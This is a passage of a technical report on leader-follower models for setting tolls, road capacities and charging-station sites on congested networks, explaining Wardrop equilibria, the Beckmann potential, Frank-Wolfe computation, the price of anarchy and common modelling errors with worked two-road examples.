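# Setting prices and sites on congested networks: leader-follower models with Wardrop equilibria

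## How drivers choose routes and when traffic settles

Pricing and siting on congested networks is a field of transport planning and mathematical optimisation concerned with how a planner should choose tolls, charging prices, road capacities or building sites when many drivers will then choose their own routes. A toll on a bridge sends some drivers to other roads, which slow down, so some of those drivers return. Traffic keeps shifting until nobody gains by changing route. Researchers call this state a Wardrop equilibrium, after the English transport analyst John Glen Wardrop, who described it in 1952.

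The planner moves first and the drivers respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Masiha, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games*, use the standard names: the planner, who fixes tolls, capacities or incentives, is the leader, and the drivers are the followers. Gairing, Harks and Klimm (2013), in *Complexity and Approximation of the Continuous Network Design Problem*, treat road building the same way, with the planner buying capacity on each road before the traffic settles. The leader's problem is bilevel, meaning that its constraints include the solution of another problem, here the drivers' equilibrium. The leader has to predict how drivers will respond in order to compare plans, so the model of the drivers has to come first.

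### The network and its drivers

A road network consists of junctions and the one-way roads between them. Traffic enters it through origin-destination pairs. Each pair is a start point and an end point with a given amount of traffic between them, for instance 400 cars an hour from one suburb to the city centre. (Gairing and colleagues, like many computer scientists, say "commodity" for the same thing.) A route is a chain of roads that leads from the origin to the destination. If $h_r$ is the traffic on route $r$ and $x_e$ the traffic on road $e$, then

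$$x_e = \sum_{r \ni e} h_r ,$$

because a road collects traffic from every route that passes over it. A traffic pattern is feasible when no route carries a negative amount and the routes of each pair $w$ together carry its whole demand $d_w$.

Each road has a delay function $t_e(x_e)$, its travel time as a function of the traffic on it. Theorists often work with affine functions, $t_e(x_e) = a_e + b_e x_e$, a fixed time plus a constant extra delay per unit of traffic. Practitioners mostly use the form that the US Bureau of Public Roads developed:

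$$t_e(x_e) = t_e^0\left(1 + \alpha\left(\frac{x_e}{u_e}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $t_e^0$ is the travel time on the empty road and $u_e$ is its practical capacity. Modellers usually set $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 4$ when they have no values fitted to local data. With these values, traffic equal to capacity adds 15 per cent to the empty-road time, and traffic at twice the capacity multiplies it by 3.4. Traffic can therefore exceed capacity in this model. In the graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) interpret the excess as demand that the road cannot serve at once, so the delay function includes the time spent queuing.

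The drivers are nonatomic, meaning so numerous that no single one affects congestion. Traffic can then be divided like a fluid, so a road may carry 12.5 cars. Boyles and colleagues say the reason for this assumption is largely computational. With whole cars, the problem becomes extremely hard even on small networks, while on a road that carries thousands of cars the rounding hardly matters. A more serious simplification is that the model is static. It treats the whole analysis period, a peak hour or perhaps three, as one steady state, so a queue that builds at eight and clears by nine appears only as an average. Dynamic models follow the queue itself, but they take more computer time, are harder to calibrate and are more sensitive to errors in the data.

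### Wardrop's condition

The equilibrium follows from two assumptions about the individual driver: each wants the quickest route, and each knows the travel times. Both suit the morning commute, which people repeat every day, better than holiday traffic. Suppose one route between an origin and a destination is quicker than another that people are using. Some of them will switch, which slows the quick route and speeds up the slow one. The switching stops only when every route in use between that origin and destination costs the same and no unused route costs less. In the notation of Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games over the Multivariate Demand Space*, a feasible pattern is a Wardrop equilibrium if each pair $w$ has a number $\lambda_w$ such that

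$$c_r = \lambda_w \ \text{ if } h_r > 0, \qquad c_r \ge \lambda_w \ \text{ if } h_r = 0,$$

for every route $r$ of that pair, where $c_r$ is the sum of the delays along the route. Any cost that adds up road by road can stand in for time, and this is how a toll will enter the model.

Boyles and colleagues work through an example with realistic delay functions. Seven thousand cars an hour choose between two roads. The first takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 cars an hour, and the second takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,200. At equilibrium, 3,376 cars take the first road and 3,624 take the second, which is then so far above capacity that both trips take 21 minutes.

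The rest of the report uses a smaller example, so that every method can be checked by hand. One unit of traffic travels from A to B, with $x_1$ on road 1 and $x_2 = 1 - x_1$ on road 2. Road 1 takes $x_1$ hours and road 2 takes $1 + x_2$ hours. If everyone takes road 1, both roads take one hour, so nobody gains by switching. With any other split, road 1 takes less than an hour and road 2 takes more, so drivers on road 2 would save time by switching. The equilibrium is therefore $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, with a total travel time of 1.

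### Why minimising the Beckmann potential gives the equilibrium

Trial and error of this kind fails on a city network, where a single origin-destination pair may have millions of conceivable routes. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten found the way round this in 1956. They constructed a function whose minimum is the equilibrium, now known as the Beckmann potential:

$$B(x) = \sum_e \int_0^{x_e} t_e(s)\, ds .$$

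To see why it works, minimise $B$ over the feasible patterns and attach a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_w$ to the requirement that the routes of pair $w$ carry its demand. The standard optimality conditions for a problem of this shape are

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial h_r} = \lambda_w \ \text{ if } h_r > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial h_r} \ge \lambda_w \ \text{ if } h_r = 0 .$$

A little more traffic on route $r$ puts the same amount on every road along it, and the derivative of each integral is the delay $t_e(x_e)$ at its upper end. Hence

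$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial h_r} = \sum_{e \in r} t_e(x_e) = c_r ,$$

and the optimality conditions turn into Wardrop's condition word for word, with the multiplier $\lambda_w$ as the equilibrium travel time. The argument also runs backwards. Delays never fall as traffic grows, so each integral is a convex function, and for a convex function under linear constraints these conditions are sufficient for a minimum as well as necessary.

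Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of traffic from a route that costs $c$ to one that costs $c'$ changes the potential $B$ by about $\varepsilon(c' - c)$. Drivers switch only when $c' < c$, so every switch lowers $B$. When $B$ can fall no further, no driver can reduce their cost by switching. Boyles and colleagues compare $B$ to potential energy and the equilibrium to a ball at the bottom of a valley.

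In the two-road example, $B = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + x_2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$. Substituting $x_2 = 1 - x_1$ gives $x_1^2 - 2x_1 + \tfrac32$, which falls until $x_1 = 1$, the equilibrium found above. The potential there is 0.5, while the total travel time is 1. The potential is lower because the integral leaves out the delay that later arrivals add to each driver's trip.

The same equilibrium has a second description, which involves no integrals. A feasible pattern $\hat x$ is an equilibrium exactly when

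$$\sum_e t_e(\hat x_e)\,(\hat x_e - x_e) \le 0 \quad \text{for every feasible } x .$$

Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality. It means that if all travel times stay fixed at their current values, no rearrangement of the traffic has a smaller total travel time. If some rearrangement did, at least one driver would be on a slower route than necessary, so $\hat x$ would not be an equilibrium. Conversely, if some drivers are on a slower route, moving a few of them to the quickest one reduces the total at the fixed times and violates the inequality. In the example, the split $x_1 = \tfrac34$, $x_2 = \tfrac14$ gives times of 0.75 and 1.25 hours. Comparing it with everyone on road 1 gives $0.75 \times (-0.25) + 1.25 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, which is positive, so the split violates the inequality and is not an equilibrium. The inequality still makes sense when the delay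 on one road depends on the traffic on another, as where two streams cross, although a potential may not exist in that case.

### Which flows are unique

If the delay functions are continuous, at least one equilibrium exists. If they are also strictly increasing, the potential is strictly convex in the road flows and has only one minimiser, so the equilibrium traffic on every road is unique and a planner gets a single prediction.

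When delays are constant over some range of traffic, equilibrium road flows may not be unique. For example, if two parallel roads each take an hour regardless of traffic, any split between them is an equilibrium. But Wang and colleagues recall a classical result that the travel time on each road is the same in every equilibrium. If two flow patterns both minimise the potential, convexity implies that the integral of each road's delay is linear between them, so the delay itself is constant over that range. Total travel time is therefore also the same in every equilibrium, but other quantities, such as the traffic past a particular school, may differ.

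Equilibrium route flows are almost never unique. Suppose 60 drivers pass two forks in succession, each offering a left and a right road that soon rejoin, so that there are four routes: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Route flows of 20, 10, 20 and 10 put 30 drivers on each road at the first fork, and 40 on the left and 20 on the right at the second. Route flows of 30, 0, 10 and 20 give the same road flows, as does any weighted average of the two patterns. In their textbook, Boyles and colleagues note that some analyses depend on who is on a road as well as how many, such as tracing which neighbourhoods gain from a project or estimating emissions, which are higher while an engine is cold. They cite a case study of Chicago in which the route flows compatible with equilibrium varied widely. The common remedy is to pick the most likely route pattern using an entropy argument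 borrowed from the physics of gases, though Boyles and colleagues acknowledge that little or no research has directly validated it.

Uniqueness also depends on the assumption that drivers respond to any difference in time. In another example in the textbook, 30 cars choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and one that takes 45 minutes plus one minute per car. At strict equilibrium, 25 cars take the constant road. If drivers tolerate a route up to two minutes slower than the best, the number on that road can settle anywhere from 23 to 27.

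### Computing an equilibrium with shortest paths

The standard algorithm for minimising the potential on a large network is the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step it replaces the potential by its linear approximation at the current traffic pattern. The slope of the potential with respect to the traffic on a road is that road's current travel time, so minimising the approximation means sending every driver along the route that is quickest at current times. Nobody needs a list of routes for that, because a shortest-path search such as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best one directly. The steps are:

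1. Start with a feasible pattern, for instance everyone on the route that is quickest when the roads are empty.
2. Compute the travel time on each road.
3. Find the quickest route for each origin-destination pair at those times and load the pair's whole demand onto it. This gives a target pattern $y$.
4. Move part of the way towards the target, to $x + \gamma(y - x)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 chosen to make the potential as small as possible along that line.
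5. Stop if the pattern is close enough to equilibrium. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 4 must move only a fraction of the drivers, because moving all of them can make the traffic flip back and forth forever. Suppose 50 cars choose between roads that take $10 + x$ and $20 + x$ minutes, where $x$ is the number of cars on the road. The first road is quicker when empty, so all 50 start there, and the times become 60 and 20. Moving everyone to the second road changes the times to 10 and 70, so everyone would then move back. The line search gives $\gamma = 0.4$, which leaves 30 cars on the first road and 20 on the second, and both trips take 40 minutes. A simpler scheme with step sizes fixed in advance at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also converges, but slowly. On a network of only seven roads, Boyles and colleagues needed 332 rounds of it to bring the average driver's time within 0.01 minutes of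 the quickest route.

Step 5 calls for a measure of closeness. The equilibrium gap compares the total travel time with what the total would be if every driver were on the currently quickest route and the times did not change:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_e x_e\, t_e(x_e)}{\sum_w d_w \lambda_w} - 1 ,$$

where $\lambda_w$ is now the quickest time available to pair $w$ in the current pattern. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. (Some authors divide by the total travel time instead; for small gaps the difference is negligible.) The numerator minus the denominator is also the largest value that the left side of the variational inequality can reach, and because the potential is convex, this difference is an upper bound on how far the potential still lies above its minimum. With half the traffic on each road in the two-road example, the times are 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 1, the quickest-route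 total is 0.5 and the gap is 1, or 100 per cent. The total travel time at this split happens to equal the equilibrium total, so a correct total is no evidence of a correct traffic pattern.

How small the gap should be depends on the use. Boyles and colleagues consider $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ sufficient for most practical purposes. *Progressive Lower Bound Evaluation for Urban Road Renovation Scheduling* (2026) uses a tolerance of 0.01 and caps the number of iterations. That saves time in a search over many schedules, but a loose tolerance can make it hard to tell which of two plans is better when their travel times differ by less than one per cent.

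Plain Frank-Wolfe is slow to reach a small gap. Its targets are always all-or-nothing patterns, the corners of the feasible set, so the method zigzags near the equilibrium and progress nearly stalls. The conjugate version, which the road renovation study uses, blends each new target with the previous one to take a more direct path. Other algorithms store flows by route or by origin. They need more memory and more careful programming but reach high precision much faster.

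The shortest-path searches, one from every origin in every round, also take substantial computing time. *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for Traffic Assignment* (Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii, 2025) reduces this work by updating only the traffic from a random subset of origins each round, which requires storing each origin's flows separately. The method clearly beat the classical one on large networks and had a smaller advantage on small ones. Such savings are especially useful to a leader, who needs a new equilibrium for every plan tested. For example, the method of Masiha and colleagues runs a Frank-Wolfe calculation each time it evaluates a candidate set of tolls or capacities.

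### The system optimum and the price of anarchy

Nothing in the equilibrium makes it good for the drivers as a group. The system optimum is the feasible pattern with the least total travel time, $\sum_e x_e t_e(x_e)$. In the two-road example the total is

$$x_1^2 + x_2(1 + x_2) = 2x_1^2 - 3x_1 + 2 ,$$

which is smallest at $x_1 = \tfrac34$, where it equals 0.875. The untolled equilibrium, with its total of 1, is worse by a factor of 8/7, about 14 per cent. At the optimum, though, the quarter of drivers on road 2 spend 1.25 hours on a trip that takes the others 0.75, and left to themselves they would move to road 1.

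The two patterns differ because a driver who joins a road counts only the delay $t_e(x_e)$ and ignores the extra time $x_e t_e'(x_e)$ that the other drivers lose. Adding this second term to each road's delay function makes the equilibrium the system optimum, provided the total time on each road is a convex function of its traffic. The two roads' delays then become $2x_1$ and $1 + 2x_2$, which are equal at $x_1 = \tfrac34$. An algorithm that computes equilibria can therefore also compute system optima if it is given the modified delay functions.

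The price of anarchy is the worst ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to total travel time at the system optimum. Many authors, Wang and colleagues among them, also use the term for the ratio in one network at one level of demand. For affine delays it is at most 4/3, whatever the network and however many origin-destination pairs it has. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved the bound, and a later proof needs little beyond the variational inequality. Let $\hat x$ be the equilibrium, $y$ the system optimum and $T$ the total travel time. Comparing $\hat x$ with $y$ in the inequality gives

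$$T(\hat x) \le \sum_e t_e(\hat x_e)\, y_e = T(y) + \sum_e \big(t_e(\hat x_e) - t_e(y_e)\big)\, y_e .$$

A road with no more traffic at equilibrium than at the optimum adds zero or less to the last sum. Any other road adds $b_e(\hat x_e - y_e)y_e$, which is largest when $y_e$ is half of $\hat x_e$. Its contribution is therefore at most $\tfrac14 b_e \hat x_e^2$, which is at most a quarter of that road's share of $T(\hat x)$. Hence $T(\hat x) \le T(y) + \tfrac14 T(\hat x)$, which rearranges to the bound.

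The bound of 4/3 for linear delays cannot be lowered. Suppose one road always takes an hour and the other takes $x$ hours when it carries $x$ units of traffic. One unit of traffic will all take the second road, for a total travel time of 1, while an even split would give 0.75. Steeper delay functions allow higher ratios: about 1.63 for quadratic delays, 1.90 for cubic delays and 2.15 for the fourth-power delays in the Bureau of Public Roads form. If delays grow to infinity at a finite capacity, the ratio has no bound. In some networks, adding a road lengthens everyone's trip, which is known as Braess's paradox.

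These are worst cases, and how near a network comes to them depends on demand. The two-road example shows the pattern when the total traffic varies:

| Total traffic | On road 2 at equilibrium | On road 2 at the system optimum | Ratio of total times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.059 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.043 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.013 |

The ratio peaks at a demand of 1, above which drivers begin to use road 2. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand*, proved that with affine delays the peak can occur only at a demand where the set of routes in use changes. The system optimum uses road 2 once demand exceeds 0.5, half the equilibrium threshold, and Wang and colleagues show that this factor of two holds for affine networks in general.

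Measurements on real networks agree with the lower end of the table. Wang and colleagues cite empirical studies in which the ratio rises and falls with demand, stays far below the worst-case bounds and returns to 1 under heavy congestion. Boyles and colleagues write that, on networks representing Istanbul and Chicago, total travel time at equilibrium is typically a few per cent above the optimum. In a large city that is still many hours, and traffic on individual roads can differ by much more between the two.

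## Writing the planner's problem

A planner cannot assign drivers to roads, but can change what each road costs them and so shift the equilibrium. The planner's problem is to find the change that leads to the best equilibrium:

$$\min_{z,\,x}\ F(z, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \in Z, \quad x \in W(z).$$

The decision $z$ might be a list of tolls or road widths, and $Z$ contains every decision that the law, the budget and the terrain allow. The vector $x$ gives the traffic on each road, and $W(z)$ is the set of Wardrop equilibria under decision $z$. The planner minimises $F$ if it measures something like total travel time, or maximises it if it measures revenue. Anjos and Neto (2026) write toll setting this way in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) use the same form for any decision that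 alters travel costs in *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games*.

The condition $x \in W(z)$ makes the problem bilevel, so the planner must compute the equilibrium for a candidate $z$ before evaluating $F$. If the condition were dropped, the planner would choose the traffic as well as the tolls, and the resulting plan would work only if drivers cooperated.

Tolls are the easiest decision to put into the road costs. A toll $\tau_e$, converted into hours at the value drivers place on their time, adds to the delay on road $e$. The Beckmann potential becomes

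$$B(x, \tau) = \sum_e \left( \int_0^{x_e} t_e(s)\, ds + \tau_e x_e \right),$$

and $W(\tau)$ is the set of traffic patterns that minimise it. The shortest-path methods of the previous section therefore compute the drivers' response to any tolls without modification.

### A toll on road 1

In the two-road example, let the planner charge a toll of $t$ hours on road 1 and nothing on road 2. (The letter $t$ without a subscript always means this toll.) While both roads are in use, their costs must be equal:

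$$x_1 + t = 1 + x_2 = 2 - x_1, \quad \text{so} \quad x_1 = 1 - \tfrac{t}{2}, \quad x_2 = \tfrac{t}{2}.$$

This holds for tolls between 0 and 2. At any higher toll road 1 stays empty. Total travel time is

$$x_1^2 + x_2(1 + x_2) = 1 - \tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{t^2}{2},$$

and revenue is $t\,(1 - \tfrac{t}{2})$.

| Toll on road 1 | Traffic on road 1 | Traffic on road 2 | Total travel time | Revenue | Cost per driver, with toll |
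|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A toll of half an hour minimises total time, and traffic then matches the system optimum. Revenue is greatest at a toll of one hour, where total time is back to 1, the same as with no toll. A private operator that maximises revenue would therefore undo the whole benefit of the toll.

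### The aim

The table also shows that any toll raises each driver's cost to $1 + t/2$, which leaves drivers worse off unless the planner returns the revenue or spends it on something they value. Total travel time excludes the toll because the money only passes from the drivers to the planner, but some planners include it in their objective. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Intelligent EV Charging Network Optimisation in Smart Cities* (Aminikalibar, Farhadi and Chli, 2026) minimises a social cost made up of travel time, queuing time and the charging fees that drivers pay, although a public authority collects those fees. In the two-road example, an objective of this kind equals $1 + t/2$, so the best toll is zero. In the charging problem, prices stay above zero because each station must also make a profit.

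A planner short of road funds might instead value an hour's worth of revenue as much as an hour of travel time. The function to minimise is then $1 - \tfrac{3t}{2} + t^2$, the best toll is 0.75, and total time is about 0.906.

Sometimes an aim is chosen more for what a solver can handle. Beck, Labbé and Schmidt (2024), in *Toll Setting with Robust Wardrop Equilibrium Conditions Under Budgeted Uncertainty*, study revenue and a bottleneck aim, which minimizes the highest ratio of traffic to practical capacity on any road. They acknowledge that they chose the bottleneck aim mainly because it is easy to turn into linear constraints. It can be a poor stand-in for travel time. If the two roads of the example have equal practical capacities, it calls for an even split of traffic, and hence a toll of one hour, but the drivers spend as long on the road as they did without a toll.

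### Limits on the plan, and demand that responds to cost

Most real plans have to respect caps. Beck and colleagues cite European Commission guidelines on toll caps and exemptions as the reason for theirs. A cap can lead planners with different aims to choose the same toll. If the law limits the toll on road 1 to 0.4 hours, raising the toll up to that limit reduces total travel time and increases revenue, so a public planner and a profit-seeking operator would both set it at 0.4 hours.

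Revenue problems also need at least one toll-free route for every origin-destination pair, because otherwise the operator's profit has no upper limit, as Lotito, Lebacque and Quadrat (2004) point out in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Pricing*. If the planner could charge the same toll on both roads of the example, nobody would change route, and revenue would grow with the toll without limit.

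That absurd result comes from holding demand fixed, when in reality some people would stay at home. Lotito and colleagues include them simply, by giving each origin-destination pair an artificial, untolled road that people "use" when they decide not to travel. Beck and colleagues rely on the same equivalence between variable and fixed demand when they assume fixed demand throughout.

Suppose the trip from A to B is worth anywhere between 0 and 2 hours to the people who might make it, spread evenly. If $x_0$ of them stay at home, they are the ones who value the trip least, so the trip is worth $2x_0$ hours to someone indifferent between going and staying, and this is the "delay" on the artificial road. Without a toll, the equilibrium is $x_0 = \tfrac13$, $x_1 = \tfrac23$, and the trip takes 40 minutes. Road 2 stays empty because it takes an hour. A toll of half an hour on road 1 raises $x_0$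 to $\tfrac12$ and lowers $x_1$ to $\tfrac12$, so the people who leave road 1 stay at home instead of switching to road 2.

Total travel time is now a bad objective, because a planner who can toll both roads could reduce it to zero by pricing everyone off the network. The usual replacement is welfare, the value of the trips people make minus the time they spend on them, which here equals $1 - x_0^2 - x_1^2$ as long as road 2 is empty. In this case the toll reduces total travel time from $\tfrac49$ to $\tfrac14$ and raises welfare from $\tfrac49$ to $\tfrac12$, the highest welfare any traffic pattern could achieve.

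### The standard families of problems

Researchers have given names to the combinations of instrument, aim and limits that come up most often.

| Family | The planner chooses | Usual aim | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best tolling | tolls on some of the roads | least total travel time | toll caps, a given set of toll roads |
| Revenue tolling | tolls on some of the roads | most revenue | toll caps, a toll-free route for every pair |
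| Continuous network design | extra capacity on existing roads | least total time plus building cost | a maximum expansion per road |
| Discrete network design | which roads to build or remove | least total travel time | a construction budget |
| Station siting | where to put charging stations, sometimes also prices | most revenue, or least cost to drivers | a budget, sometimes a profit floor |

**Second-best tolling.** The planner may toll only a given set of roads, whereas in first-best tolling it may toll every road. In *A Cardinality-Constrained Approach to Combinatorial Bilevel Congestion Pricing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) have the planner choose tolls between zero and a cap on those roads, with zero tolls on all others, to minimise total travel time at the resulting equilibrium. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) traces this restriction to work by Verhoef and describes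 toll caps that differ from road to road as a later generalisation.

*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) gives a small example on a network with Braess's paradox, where the planner can toll only the central road and minimises total travel time plus a penalty on the toll. The best toll, 2.03, takes almost all traffic off that road, so hardly anyone pays it, unlike in the two-road example. The resulting traffic pattern is very close to the system optimum.

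In a harder version, the planner also chooses which roads to toll, up to a maximum of $\kappa$. Guo and colleagues note that, with $m$ candidate roads, trying every set of $\kappa$ roads would mean solving $m!/(\kappa!\,(m-\kappa)!)$ separate tolling problems. For five sites among a hundred roads, that is about 75 million.

In the continuous version of network design, *Cardinality-Constrained Bilevel Capacity Expansion* (Guo and Li, 2025) lets the planner add capacity $y_e$ to each road, up to a maximum, to minimise total travel time plus the building cost weighted by $\eta$. The extra capacity enters the delay function, so the road is quicker at any given level of traffic.

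Suppose that adding capacity $y$ to road 1 of the example lowers its delay to $x_1/(1+y)$ and that the weighted building cost is $y/4$. Everyone still takes road 1, so the planner minimises $1/(1+y) + y/4$. The best choice is $y = 1$, which halves the travel time and brings the sum to 0.75. Widening road 2 instead, so that its delay is $1 + x_2/(1+y)$, does not reduce travel time, since nobody uses that road at equilibrium. A planner who assumed that drivers follow instructions would wrongly expect a benefit, because with $y = 1$ on road 2, total time at the system optimum falls from 0.875 to 0.833.

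Guo and Li also explain why such a model needs a limit on the number of roads widened. Without one, the optimal plan may widen every eligible road a little. Planners in Anaheim, California, have recently identified hundreds of road segments as candidates, and widening them all would either paralyse the network or take decades.

In discrete network design, the planner decides whether to build each road instead of how much capacity to add. These decisions change which routes exist as well as their travel costs. Discrete design also includes removing roads, which can reduce travel times because of Braess's paradox. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) lists a mixed type that combines new roads with extra capacity on old ones.

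**Station siting.** Some older siting models treat drivers as fixed points of demand and place chargers to cover as many of them as possible within a certain radius. Nankali and Levin (2025), in *An Exact Solution Algorithm for the Bi-Level Optimization Problem of Electric Vehicles*, criticise these models for ignoring how drivers change their routes in response to the stations. In their model, the planner chooses which candidate sites to build on, within a budget, to maximise charging revenue. Drivers then choose a route and a station together to minimise travel and charging costs, using only routes that their battery allows.

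Aminikalibar and colleagues let the planner choose the number of chargers $n_i$ and the price $p_i$ at each location $i$. A driver's option is a pair, a route and a place to charge along it. The time spent queuing is the number of arrivals divided by what the chargers there can serve, so a station behaves much like a congested road. If $v_i$ is the number of cars that charge at $i$, $e_i$ the wholesale cost of electricity per car and $T_i$ the rent and upkeep per charger, the profit floor is

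$$p_i v_i \ \ge\ \pi\,(e_i v_i + n_i T_i) \quad \text{for every location } i,$$

where $\pi = 1.2$ would guarantee a margin of 20 per cent. Both sides depend on $v_i$, which the drivers determine. This couples the limits to the equilibrium as well as the aim: a price that is high enough on paper can fail the test because it drives customers away. The floor also applies to each station separately, so a busy station cannot subsidise a quiet one.

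A search for earlier work on these problems should cover more than one field. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) finds that only a few of the bilevel transport models it reviews have Wardrop drivers at the lower level. Beck and colleagues, who come from mathematical optimisation, knew of only one earlier work on toll setting with Wardrop drivers, but Guo and colleagues, from transport engineering, review several, the earliest from 1996.

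### Pricing when roads do not congest

Many of the remaining bilevel transport models assume that travel times do not depend on traffic. The toll-setting version goes back to Labbé, Marcotte and Savard (1998), in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing*. A leader sets tolls on some of the roads to maximise revenue, and each driver takes the cheapest path, tolls included. Bui, Gendron and Carvalho (2021), in *A Catalog of Formulations for the Network Pricing Problem*, state it in full. If $d_w$ drivers travel between pair $w$, and $r_w$ is a cheapest path for them under tolls $\tau$, the leader solves

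$$\max_{\tau \ge 0}\ \sum_w d_w \sum_{e \in r_w} \tau_e ,$$

where the inner sum runs over the toll roads on the path. Here too each pair needs a toll-free path.

*An Approximation Algorithm for Stackelberg Network Pricing* (Roch, Marcotte and Savard, 2005) shows that, for a single origin-destination pair, the leader can never earn more per driver than the cost of the cheapest toll-free path minus the cost of the cheapest path when all tolls are zero. With only one toll road, the leader can always reach this limit. With several, the leader may earn less, because a driver can skip one toll road and still use another.

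With congestion, drivers leave a toll road gradually as the toll rises, because each departure makes the road a little quicker for the rest. Without it, all the drivers of a pair stay until the toll reaches a threshold, and then all of them leave. Congestion also links the pairs. Anjos and Neto stress that with fixed costs the lower level splits into a separate shortest-path problem for each pair, while a Wardrop equilibrium must be found for all pairs together, since their drivers slow each other down on shared roads.

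The two-road example shows how far off a congestion-free model can be. If the planner measures today's travel times, one hour on each road, and holds them fixed, the model predicts that any toll on road 1 would send everyone to road 2, so road 1 can earn nothing. If the planner instead uses the empty-road times of 0 and 1, the model predicts revenue of 1 at a toll of one hour. The true maximum is 0.5. Fixed times are a reasonable approximation where traffic is light or where the toll-payers are a small part of it, such as one firm's lorries on a motorway.

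### When several equilibria are possible

The general form is incomplete when $W(z)$ contains more than one traffic pattern, because $F$ may then take several values for the same decision. Suppose road 1 takes 0 hours and road 2 takes 1 hour, whatever the traffic, and road 1 has a toll of 1. Counting the toll as one hour, drivers find the two roads equally attractive, so every split of traffic is an equilibrium and the revenue can be anything from 0 to 1.

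Most authors make the optimistic assumption, that among the possible equilibria the one best for the planner occurs. Beck and colleagues point out that this is built into the usual notation. A problem that maximises over $\tau$ and $x$ together lets the planner pick the equilibrium. The pessimistic assumption is that the worst one occurs. For a revenue aim the two problems are

$$\max_{\tau}\ \max_{x \in W(\tau)} F(\tau, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\tau}\ \min_{x \in W(\tau)} F(\tau, x).$$

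With constant delays, the optimistic planner sets a toll of 1 and assumes it will earn 1. The pessimistic planner has no best toll, because the guaranteed revenue equals the toll for tolls just below 1 but drops to 0 at 1.

In pricing, the difference is usually harmless. Roch and colleagues observe that a cautious leader can subtract a small amount from every toll on the most profitable path, which makes it strictly the cheapest and brings in almost the optimistic revenue. In the example, a toll of 0.99 guarantees revenue of 0.99. If tolls must be set in quarter-hour steps, the guaranteed revenue is only 0.75, and the optimistic forecast is a third too high. A planner who chooses sites while a regulator fixes the prices cannot lower them in this way, so the forecast may depend entirely on how drivers break ties.

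When delays strictly increase with traffic, the equilibrium traffic on each road is unique, as Li and colleagues require in their general formulation. The two assumptions then agree for any objective that depends only on road traffic, but they can still differ for one that depends on which drivers use each road.

### Drivers are not a fleet

One mistake in writing the lower level is easy to make and hard to see in the formulas. Someone who wants to say that "drivers minimise their costs" may write that the traffic of each origin-destination pair $w$ minimises

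$$C_w = \sum_{r} h_r\, c_r ,$$

the total cost of the group, summed over its routes. That is a different model. A group that minimises its total cost takes into account that each extra car on a road slows its other cars, which is exactly what independent drivers ignore. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018) treats the two models side by side: in Wardrop's, each pair is a continuum of selfish users, and in the other, each pair is a single player who splits a flow between routes. The second suits a delivery company or any other fleet with a dispatcher. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (2012) makes the same link from the other side, since a coalition of small drivers behaves like one such player.

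In the two-road example all the traffic belongs to one pair. If it is modelled as a fleet, it minimises $x_1(x_1 + t) + x_2(1 + x_2)$, which gives $x_1 = (3 - t)/4$. With no toll, three quarters of the traffic takes road 1, which is the system optimum, so the planner would conclude that the road needs no toll. Independent drivers would then produce a total time of 1, whereas a toll of half an hour would reduce it to 0.875. An operator looking for revenue would set the toll too high. The fleet model gives a best toll of 1.5 hours, with revenue of 0.5625, but independent drivers would pay only 0.375 in total at that toll, less than the 0.5 they would pay at a toll of one hour.

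Aminikalibar and colleagues make this mistake in print. They first state the planner's problem with one minimisation of average cost for each origin-destination group, which is the fleet model. They later give the correct condition, that every option in use costs no more than any other option, and substitute it into the problem they solve. A reader who coded the first version would get a different answer from theirs.

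The error shrinks when many separate players share the traffic. *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (Haurie and Marcotte, 1983) studies a game whose players are origin-destination pairs and shows that, under suitable assumptions, its total traffic approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. If $n$ equal fleets share the untolled two-road network, the traffic on road 1 is $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, which is 0.75 with one fleet, 0.83 with two and 0.95 with ten.

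A model can safely impose the constraint either by requiring Wardrop's condition directly for every route or by minimising the Beckmann potential, tolls included, once over the traffic of all pairs together. Setting all tolls to zero and comparing the costs of the routes in use reveals the error in a finished model. In the fleet version of the example, these costs are 0.75 and 1.25 hours, so independent drivers would switch to the faster route.

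## When every road can be tolled

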